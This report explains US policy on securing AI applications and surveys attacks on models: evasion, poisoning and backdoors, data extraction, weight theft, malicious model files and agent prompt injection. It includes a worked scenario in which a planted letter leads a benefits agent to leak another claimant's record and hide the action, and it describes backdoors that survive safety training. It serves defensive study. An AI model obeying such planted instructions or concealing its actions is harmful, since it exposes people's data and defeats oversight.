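# Cybersecurity of AI applications as a priority of government policy

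## What does it mean to secure an AI application, and which federal bodies are responsible?

Securing an AI application means protecting software that relies on a trained model from people who want to steal from it, tamper with it, misuse it or shut it down. The application includes the model, the data it consults, the interfaces through which people reach it and any tools it can operate. Ordinary security practice covers much of this, because AI applications run on ordinary computers and have ordinary bugs. The newer difficulty is that outsiders can write text and data that influence what the software does. Since 2023, security and technology firms have pressed the United States government to treat the problem as a priority, and half a dozen federal bodies now have some role in addressing it.

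On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one and leaves earlier regulations, contracts and presidential orders unchanged. The term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. A federal report would therefore call a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits "Super Intelligence", although researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best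 human minds at nearly everything.

Usage is inconsistent so far. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on State Department and Energy Department pages in early December, and California's governor has ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the federal order imposes no duty on private parties, carries no penalty and cannot change a statute, which only Congress can do. This report therefore uses "AI", except in official names. Readers searching for federal guidance will need both terms, because the same project may have an old title and a new one.

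### One application and its parts

A federal benefits office might use an AI assistant to help clerks answer mail. If a claimant wrote that she had moved house and asked why her payment had gone down, the assistant would read the scanned letter, look up her record, find the rule that applies and draft a reply for a clerk to check. The government already runs a related application. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the federal portal America.gov, which Trump unveiled in September, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services, and the administration expects to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment.

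The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model or alter it. Ordinary code surrounds the model. This code first combines the office's standing instructions (cite the rule, be polite, never disclose another person's details), the claimant's letter and some passages from the benefits manual for reference into one text. The model then produces either a draft reply or a request to use a tool, in this case a search of the records database. If it requests the search, the code runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The code also relies on third-party packages for jobs such as reading scans.

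The office probably controls only some of this. If it rents the model from a company, the weights stay on the company's servers and the office has to trust the company to protect them. The office does control the instructions, the manual and, most importantly, which records the search tool can open.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, divides such systems in much the same way. It is developing control overlays, which are sets of safeguards, such as access limits and logging, selected from its general catalogue and adapted to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that had "AI Systems" in its title until 20 October 2026, lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings among the components. NIST plans separate overlays for assistants that use a generative model,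 predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The benefits assistant belongs with the assistants while it only drafts. Once it can change an address or post the letter itself, it is closer to an agent, and the same mistake does more harm.

NIST wants the overlays to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional goals of computer security. Each has a clear meaning in the benefits office.

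Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information get it. This most obviously applies to the claimants' records, though the vendor would also want to protect its model weights. An attacker could break confidentiality without directly accessing the database, by sending a letter worded to make the assistant include someone else's record in its reply.

Integrity means that the data and the software stay as their owners intended. If someone edits the reference manual to show a lower income limit, the assistant will give fluent, cited answers that turn away people who qualify. A clerk who trusts the citations may not notice the error for weeks.

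Availability means that the system works when people need it. A flood of very long letters or an outage at the company that hosts the model could make the assistant unavailable. How much that matters depends on whether the clerks can still do the job by hand.

All of these can hold even when the assistant misreads a rule and refuses an eligible widow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* likewise notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST has not been consistent about whether such failures count as security problems. For its incident-response guidance, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Yet in January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* included harmful actions that a model takes without any attacker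 among the security risks of agents. That is defensible for agents, which can do damage on their own. For the benefits assistant, it is easier to use a stricter definition in which security involves an attacker and accuracy testing covers other mistakes.

### Securing AI, defending with AI, and defending against AI

Policy papers tend to group three different jobs under AI and cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, separates them into Secure, Defend and Thwart.

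In the benefits office, Secure means protecting the assistant itself, including its data, weights, tools and packages. Defend means giving the office's security staff AI tools, such as a model that picks out the few login alerts, among thousands, that need a person's attention. Thwart means preparing for attackers who use AI. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) gives deepfakes aimed at staff, AI-written fraud and agents that exploit software flaws by themselves as examples. An attacker might phone the help desk using a clone of the director's voice, and the office would face that threat even if it had never bought an AI product. The term "security of AI" refers only to Secure, because that is the only one of the three in which the AI is what needs protecting.

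An agency that confuses using AI for security with securing its AI applications could spend its whole "AI security" budget on alert-sorting software and leave its AI assistant as exposed as before. Official names can add to the confusion. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to find and patch flaws in software generally.

Merging the three jobs is somewhat understandable because they overlap. The model that sorts alerts is an AI system, and an attacker who can write text into the login records can try to mislead it. Another model may have written the hostile letter to the benefits office. NIST quotes Barbara Cuthill, who helped write the draft, as saying that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three." She is probably right, but an organisation that does one job well can still do another badly.

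The draft makes the boundary harder to maintain because, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains, it leaves "AI" undefined and counts anything that uses AI capabilities, even an entire organisation, as an AI system. On that reading, the whole benefits office is an AI system, and securing it would include nearly everything its security staff already do. NIST may yet tighten this wording. It took comments until the end of January 2026 and is still reviewing them, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* (the project's present name).

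### Who does what

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for securing that agency's systems, so responsibility for the assistant starts with the benefits office and its parent department. Other federal bodies also have a role, giving them orders, standards or help.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the defence of civilian agencies' systems and can issue directives that those agencies must follow. NIST writes the standards and the catalogue of safeguards but has no power to regulate.

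A small centre within NIST has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its role to be more or less the same. It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI. The centre helps to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and tests what models can do, particularly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with their developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Testing whether a model could help a hacker belongs to the Thwart side, and the benefits office can learn little from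 it about whether its own assistant would leak a record.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence and code-making agency of the War Department (formerly the Department of Defense), helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides how strong a model's hacking ability must be before the government treats the model as a special case. In October 2026 the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center joined CISA and CAISSI in publishing voluntary advice on incidents during AI training and testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The War Department defends its own information systems. In November it renamed its AI office "the Department of War Super Intelligence Office", according to a Pentagon release reproduced in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a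 report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Two White House offices also have a role. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' spending and issues memoranda telling them how to carry out laws and presidential orders. The National Cyber Director, currently Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy among the agencies. He may also help run CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that he has co-managed CAISI since about April 2026 with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and that the White House plans to bring three of the centre's officials under the two men. The report relies on unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had commented.

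The arrangement may not last. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the force has 120 days, until early 2027, to produce recommendations, including on cybersecurity.

### What binds whom

These bodies use instruments that vary widely in how binding they are, and a headline about a new federal "AI security rule" can refer to any of them. The table ranks the instruments from most to least binding.

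| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Anyone it covers, private firms included |
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies |
| Binding operational directive | CISA | Federal civilian agencies |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | The executive agencies it addresses |
| NIST guidance | NIST | Nobody by itself; some agencies and contractors through other rules |
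| Request for information | Any agency | Nobody |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A CISA directive usually sets specific tasks and deadlines, and the 2014 act requires civilian agencies to comply, so a directive may affect a security officer at the benefits office more directly than an executive order that mostly tells other officials to write documents. The executive order ranks higher because it can direct those officials to act. Executive Order 14409, for example, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to release directives through CISA.

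Executive orders have two weaknesses. They last only as long as a president wants them. Trump's replacement order of January 2025, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, describes President Biden's main AI order, number 14110 of October 2023, as already "revoked". Executive orders also depend on money and on goodwill inside the government. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Order 14409 is subject to available funds and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so a claimant whose records leak cannot sue over an agency's failure to meet one of its deadlines.

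An OMB memorandum addresses agencies, but it can affect companies through federal purchasing. Under Trump's 2025 order against bias in language models, OMB had to write the implementing guidance, and federal contracts for such models had to include clauses that could make vendors pay for violations, HSToday's *Trump signs trio of AI focused executive orders* reported. Firms that don't sell to the government could ignore these requirements.

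NIST guidance can become binding in a similar way. The Cyber AI Profile is voluntary for most organisations, as Betancourt notes. But contractors must apply SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of safeguards, under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes. If the benefits office rents its assistant as a cloud service, the vendor will therefore have met many of those requirements before the first letter arrives. The overlays for AI are still in development and would become binding only if another rule adopted them.

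The table does not cover voluntary commitments by companies. On the day of the renaming order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits for the most advanced models. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks such promises can still have legal consequences. A regulator might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, buyers might write the same terms into contracts, and courts or insurers might come to see those terms as the ordinary standard of care, even for firms that never signed. This is a forecast, as no case on the accord has been decided yet, and law firms have an interest in telling clients that voluntary documents matter.

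A request for information does not bind anyone, including the agency that issues it. It matters because it comes before the agency decides what to do. NIST's request on AI agents, which closed on 9 March 2026, asked developers, users and security researchers for case studies and recommendations. NIST plans to use the responses in writing guidelines, which will also be voluntary.

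## How are models, their data and their software supply chain attacked?

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the code that causes it. If a benefits office's search tool let a clerk open records she had no right to see, a programmer could find the line that skipped the check, correct it and send out a patch. A model's errors are harder to fix because they come from its weights, often billions of them, and nobody chooses the value of any single weight. A training program adjusts them until the outputs are good enough on the training examples. If the model misreads a doctored payslip, its makers may be able to reproduce the error repeatedly without knowing what to change.

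*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) draws on a workshop of security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials to explain why weaknesses in models are hard to find and fix. A model's weaknesses depend on how its training data and training method interact, so they are hard to predict before training ends, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all afterwards. Fixing a weakness may mean retraining the model, which is expensive and can make it perform worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no fix works. A fix may also not work on other copies of a shared model, because organisations adapt them to their own data or keep training them. It can even be hard to say what counts as a vulnerability, because the same input can be an attack or ordinary use. For example, someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be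 trying to evade it or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

Musser and colleagues expected companies to keep running some systems with known weaknesses and to concentrate on limiting the damage. They didn't think the problem was entirely new, since spammers have been dodging filters for decades. But a policy that relies on patching, such as the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for, probably does little about such weaknesses.

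*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025, 2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks on models by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may aim to break availability, integrity or confidentiality, which the taxonomy calls privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, which means getting round the limits an owner has put on a model's outputs. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a "black-box" attacker can only send it inputs and look at the results. The taxonomy also covers prompt injection, which is most dangerous in agents. It excludes break-ins to the underlying servers, which it treats as a matter for ordinary computer security.

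### Evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. If a benefits office checks identities with a model that compares a selfie with a driving licence photo, an attacker only needs to be able to submit pictures. Having the model's weights makes the attack much easier.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to alter a picture so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If x is the original picture, f the model and t the wanted answer, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t. The attacker can use the weights to work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker moves the model's answer towards t. Two standard techniques do this. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once by the same small amount. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within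 a set limit whenever the total change exceeds it. The altered picture can look the same as the original to a person.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can submit variations of an input and watch how the model's scores or decisions change. The better methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a stand-in model, build a deceptive image that fools it and then try that image on the real model. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. Researchers have also made such attacks work with physical objects, including printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that made a model misread road signs.

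Real attackers have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks faces for state unemployment offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its system. People wore masks, used deepfakes or submitted images of someone else to try to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure doesn't show how many succeeded, but federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud.

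Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Because the study covered only uncertain cases, it would have missed any evasion that made the detector confidently wrong. The more sophisticated attacks on security products, such as a universal bypass of Cylance's malware detector, were demonstrations by researchers.

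Three kinds of defence have held up reasonably well. In adversarial training, developers generate deceptive inputs and train the model to answer them correctly. This takes a lot of computing power and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for some inputs and against changes below a certain size. Formal verification proves properties of the network directly, but does not yet scale to large models.

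Other defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences by designing an attack for each. A benefits office would probably do better to have a person check doubtful cases, although a good deepfake can fool people too.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data. This can be as simple as posting material somewhere the developer collects data. Someone who controls the training code or the model itself can do the same damage more directly.

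The crudest poisoning attacks make a model less accurate overall. In an early demonstration, researchers sent a spam filter junk mail that contained long runs of words from legitimate messages, and the filter started to block legitimate mail. Developers usually notice these attacks because accuracy drops. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because the model fails only on cases the attacker has chosen. If someone taught a fraud-scoring model to treat claims that name one particular employer as legitimate, its average accuracy would barely change.

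A backdoor makes a model go wrong when a chosen trigger appears. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a category of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category. Other researchers have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. They have also built backdoors without changing the labels, which matters because real attackers often can't change them. For example, a criminal can upload a malicious program to a virus-sharing site, but antivirus software assigns its label.

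Large language models give attackers more opportunities because their developers collect training text from all over the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, for efficient training. Some publishers of training sets distribute only a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains at modest cost and replace their pages. Researchers have used poisoning to make coding assistants suggest insecure code and to plant a phrase that switches off a model's refusals. Some backdoors survive later training, including safety training.

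An attacker may not need to reach the training data, since editing the benefits office's manual would also change the assistant's answers. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document in a reference collection can be enough to steer a language model's replies. The best protection is the ordinary practice of controlling who can add documents and recording changes.

Poisoning has happened outside laboratories, but the well-documented cases are old or specialised. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and the company took it down in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. All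 three systems kept learning from material that strangers supplied. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world, and they give no field case of a hidden backdoor in a large language model. A successful backdoor would be hard to find, though, so the lack of cases is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that is easier to detect.

Developers can filter out training examples that look unusual, train several models on separate slices of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote, or inspect a finished model for backdoor triggers. Filtering works best when much of the data is poisoned, but a careful attacker will poison only a little. Most trigger-detection tools are designed to find a fixed pattern in a fixed place. One inspection method requires training thousands of comparison models first, which hardly any agency could afford.

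For web data, a publisher can issue a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each page so that developers can check that it hasn't changed since, but a hash can't show that the page was clean to begin with. Some backdoors may be impossible to detect even in principle. Khaddaj and colleagues found that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues have described backdoors that are mathematically undetectable, though it is unclear whether anyone could make them work in practice.

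### Extracting private data

Models memorise some of their training data, and people who can query them can sometimes extract it. The benefits office runs this risk if it trains a model on past claimants' letters. If the assistant instead looks up a record only when it needs one, the record never enters the weights, and the risk depends on which records the search tool is allowed to open.

The simplest attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Training reduces a model's error (its "loss") on the examples it sees, so the attacker measures the model's error on the record. If that error is lower than the average for training examples, the record was probably in the training set. A more accurate method, LiRA, trains comparison models with and without the record and tests which group the target model resembles. Membership alone can be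 sensitive. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a neighbour's record was used reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.

Attackers can extract training text from language models. An attacker supplies the beginning of a passage, collects what the model produces next and uses membership inference to pick out the continuations that the model has memorised. Researchers have recovered email addresses, phone numbers and, starting from a single sentence, fragments of New York Times articles. Larger models tend to memorise more, and attackers who already know more can extract more. The results are not always reliable, as a model may attach a real address to the wrong person. The evidence for these attacks comes from researchers. Vassilev and colleagues list field cases of evasion and poisoning, but none of these attacks.

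The strongest defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result very much. Formally, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the training procedure, then for any set of outcomes S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. But small values also make models less accurate, so organisations choose large ones. The Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value, including a record could make an outcome more than 300 million times as likely, which is hardly a guarantee. This is the worst case, and actual protection may be much better. Auditors estimate the actual protection by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether they can extract them. Differential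 privacy protects only individual records, so it doesn't stop an attacker from inferring facts about a whole group or copying the model.

### Copying a model and stealing its weights

If a company rents out access to a model, customers can use the model's answers to build an imitation. The attacker needs an account and enough money or patience to send many queries. Typically the attacker chooses informative questions, records the answers and trains a new model on the pairs. For simple models, the attacker can sometimes treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights. Tramèr and colleagues first did this to several online services. Researchers have also recovered small models from the electromagnetic signals a device gives off, which requires being close to the device.

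The theoretical limits on extracting a model are less reassuring than they sound, because a competitor would be satisfied with a copy that is nearly as good. Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible and that even finding a model that always behaves identically is, in general, computationally intractable. Large commercial models also leak a little of their structure. Using only queries, Carlini and colleagues worked out the internal width of some production language models and the weights of one layer, up to certain symmetries.

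A provider can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious ones and return less detail with each answer, for example by withholding the probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined and well-funded attackers can get round such measures. Theft can be hard to detect because a thief's individual queries may look just like a customer's.

Attackers usually steal the weights themselves through a break-in, a leaked password or a dishonest employee. The thief gets the exact model and can run it without query limits or monitoring. Further training can remove its refusals. The thief can also use the copy to work out inputs that fool the original, so a stolen identity checker would put the benefits office at risk even if the thief never ran it as a service. The usual defences are to restrict and monitor access, and they have to work before the theft because the owner can't recall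 a copied file.

An attacker could reach private AI models with access tokens that people have left in shared files by mistake. These tokens work like passwords for software. In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of the security firm Lasso Security searched for them on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Lanyado (2023) reported in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that 1,681 of the tokens he found still worked. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 10,000 private models.

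Of the tokens, 655 allowed changes as well as reading, 77 of them to organisations' accounts, and 14 popular datasets were open to alteration. The 77 matter most, because an attacker could have used them to tamper with models that people download by the million. The researchers demonstrated this access by creating an empty project called "test" in Meta's account. Lasso told the owners, many of whom cancelled their tokens the same day. Lanyado reported no criminal use, so the incident is better described as a demonstration on live systems than as a theft. Lasso sells security products for language models, but its count is still fairly convincing because the researchers checked each token against Hugging Face's own service.

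### Malicious code in shared files

People often share models in files that can contain more than weights. Python's "pickle" format, for example, can include commands that a computer runs when it loads the file. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, this can make sharing models dangerous, and the site scans public files for such commands. The newer Safetensors format avoids the problem by storing the weights without commands.

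Criminals or pranksters have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the user's machine. In early 2024 the software company JFrog scanned models on Hugging Face, and its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one that opened a remote command line, which would let an attacker take over the computer. JFrog's researchers loaded the model on a decoy machine stocked with fake secrets to see what the attacker would do.

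Counts of malicious models on Hugging Face differ. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) reports that JFrog found roughly 100, excluding false positives. A news report on the same research, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), implies a total of ten, referring to one model and "the other nine truly malicious models". The most likely explanation is that the larger count includes files that ran hidden code without harming anyone, such as other researchers' experiments, so ten is the safer figure for real attacks.

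Counts from scanners are much larger and need even more careful reading. Help Net Security's *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models* reports that Protect AI, a company that sells model scanners, had found more than 3,300 models that could run unauthorised code among over 400,000 on Hugging Face, or under 1%. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The share had risen to nearly 4%, but this doesn't show that attacks became more common, because "suspicious" is a looser test than being able to run code.

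JFrog, which has a competing scanner, claims that it can eliminate 96% of the false alarms from scanners on the site. JFrog has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is even roughly right, most of the flags are false alarms. Protect AI presumably relied on counts like these when its *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned the White House of "thousands" of models with backdoors.

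Hugging Face generally labels doubtful models but leaves them up, leaving people to download them at their own risk, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. But after the security firm ReversingLabs reported a set of malicious models, Hugging Face deleted them and improved its scanner, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*.

A safer file format still leaves models exposed if attackers can compromise the system that converts them. Hugging Face ran an automated service that converted old files to Safetensors, and researchers demonstrated that they could impersonate it using a malicious model. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to any project that trusted the service, and so replaced its models.

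### Compromised software packages

The best-documented supply-chain attack on AI developers came through a software package rather than a model. PyTorch is a free software library for building and training models. In December 2022, its experimental "nightly" version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's maintainers kept in their own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software. The standard installer gave PyPI priority, so it downloaded that package instead.

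According to PyTorch's notice of 31 December 2022, anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. When a program used the package, it collected the computer's name, the user's name, the environment variables (where developers often keep passwords), the user's SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder, then sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The maintainers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, removed the nightly versions that relied on it, and registered a harmless package on PyPI under the name they chose for its replacement.

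The damage was limited because the stable version was unaffected and the malicious code ran only if a program explicitly loaded torchtriton, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. PyTorch did not say how many victims there were. According to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and developers whose keys had been taken would have had to replace them anyway.

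Conventional tools can deal with much of this. An agency can specify the exact versions of the packages it installs, get them from an index it controls, accept model weights only as Safetensors files and scan all other files. These measures won't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the weights file contains only numbers and the harmful behaviour comes from what the model learned.

Testing a model may not reveal an attack either. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with less precision, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built language models that behave well at full precision but harmfully once compressed, so an agency could test the safe version and deploy the harmful one. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and limit what its outputs can do. This is fairly easy for the benefits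 assistant while it only drafts letters, because a clerk reads each one before it goes out.

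## Why are AI agents harder to protect than other software?

An AI agent uses tools to take several actions in a row, such as looking up a record, changing an address and sending a letter. Offices adopt agents partly to save clerks' time, and they save little if a clerk has to check each action. Once an agent can act, anyone who can influence its output, including everyone who writes to the office, can influence claimants' records and payments.

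### Instructions and data in one text

Ordinary software can have a related weakness. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the "name" box, a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name.

Language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive everything as one sequence of text. The code around the benefits assistant does mark which parts of that text are the office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the claimant's letter. Developers also train the model to give the office's instructions priority, which is known as an instruction hierarchy.

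*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why assigning priorities to labelled parts of a model's input gives weaker protection than it appears to. The paper is adapted from a filing to NIST by Perplexity, a company that sells AI agents. The code joins the labelled parts into a single sequence before the model processes them, and nothing in the model's design stops text from a low-priority part from affecting the output. The model follows the priorities only because of a tendency it acquired in training, and other tendencies work against it. Models give more weight to recent text, and developers train them to be helpful and to do what the latest request asks.

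Newer models follow the hierarchy better, but most tests of this use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to write in capitals. Researchers have also found that tone and phrasing often affect a model more than the labels do. Wu and colleagues tried attaching the label to every fragment of text inside the model, instead of only marking where each part begins. Li and colleagues think this is promising, although the model still has to learn what the labels mean.

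Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, as when a visitor to a public chatbot tries to get around its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read during someone else's task, such as a web page, an email or a letter. Indirect injection is usually worse for an agent's owner because the attacker can use another person's access, while a visitor who tricks a public chatbot normally starts with only a visitor's access.

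### How a letter becomes an action

Suppose the benefits office has given its assistant two more tools, one for changing a claimant's address and one for sending letters. An attacker writes in to report that he has moved. One paragraph of his letter, meant for the assistant rather than the clerk, is worded as an office procedure that requires the assistant to look up another named claimant and enclose her payment history with the letter confirming his new address.

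The scanning package turns the whole letter into text, including that paragraph, and the model outputs a request to search for the other claimant's record. The code checks whether the assistant's account may open that record, and it may, because the assistant handles everyone's mail. The model then uses the search result to write a letter containing the payment history and outputs a request to post it. The posting tool sends the letter to the address the attacker supplied.

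Every component worked as its programmers intended. The database released a record to an account with permission to see it, and the logs will contain an authorised search followed by an authorised letter, so tools that look for break-ins won't detect the attack. Security specialists call this a confused-deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets an authorised program to act for him.

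The clerk may not notice either, since she might see only the assistant's closing message saying it has updated the address and sent a confirmation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for attackers that included this kind of concealment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The full record of the agent's actions would reveal this, but these records are too long and complicated for most people to check.

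### What memory, other agents and broad access add

Some agents keep notes between tasks, and an instruction planted in a letter can remain in those notes even after the letter is deleted. If the assistant saved a false rule from the attacker's letter, such as that claims from a certain adviser need no proof of income, the rule could affect cases handled weeks later by clerks who never saw the letter. Mistakes can spread the same way without an attacker when an agent stores an incorrect fact and later decisions depend on it.

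Larger systems split the work among several agents. The benefits office might have an intake agent that reads the mail and a payments agent that can change bank details. The intake agent can't change those details itself, but it sends messages to the payments agent, which has no sure way to tell whether a message reflects what the clerk asked for or what a letter contained. An agent with little access can therefore cause a more privileged one to do things that the first agent couldn't. Each handover also makes it harder to work out afterwards who authorised what. Cohen and colleagues have described injections that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

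Handovers between agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. If one agent in a chain fails, the others may stall or keep retrying, and the retries put more load on shared systems.

Agents also tend to need more access than conventional programs. A programmer who writes a script to change addresses knows which records it will touch, but nobody knows in advance exactly which steps an agent will take, so it is easiest to give it access to everything it might need. Add-ons can widen that access. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to a user's files and messaging apps, add-ons run inside the central program and inherit all its privileges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that poor configuration and weak authentication can turn a small manipulation of one model into a much wider breach.

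Offices have long given staff more access than their jobs require. Li and colleagues argue that this was tolerable because most people act in good faith, many of the rest fear getting caught, and everyone works fairly slowly. None of these limits applies to a hijacked agent, which could open hundreds of records in the time a clerk takes to read one.

### How well do defences against injection work?

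Developers can use filters meant to detect planted instructions, and can change the prompt or the model's training to make the model less likely to follow them. Both approaches can look very effective in tests that use old attacks.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described an early test in January 2025. The staff used AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated setting, such as an office or a bank, and plants a hostile instruction in the data it has to read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest attack already in the suite worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others, and the best one worked 81% of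 the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the office.

That model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% is still instructive, because a developer who ran only the standard suite would have reported 11% in good faith.

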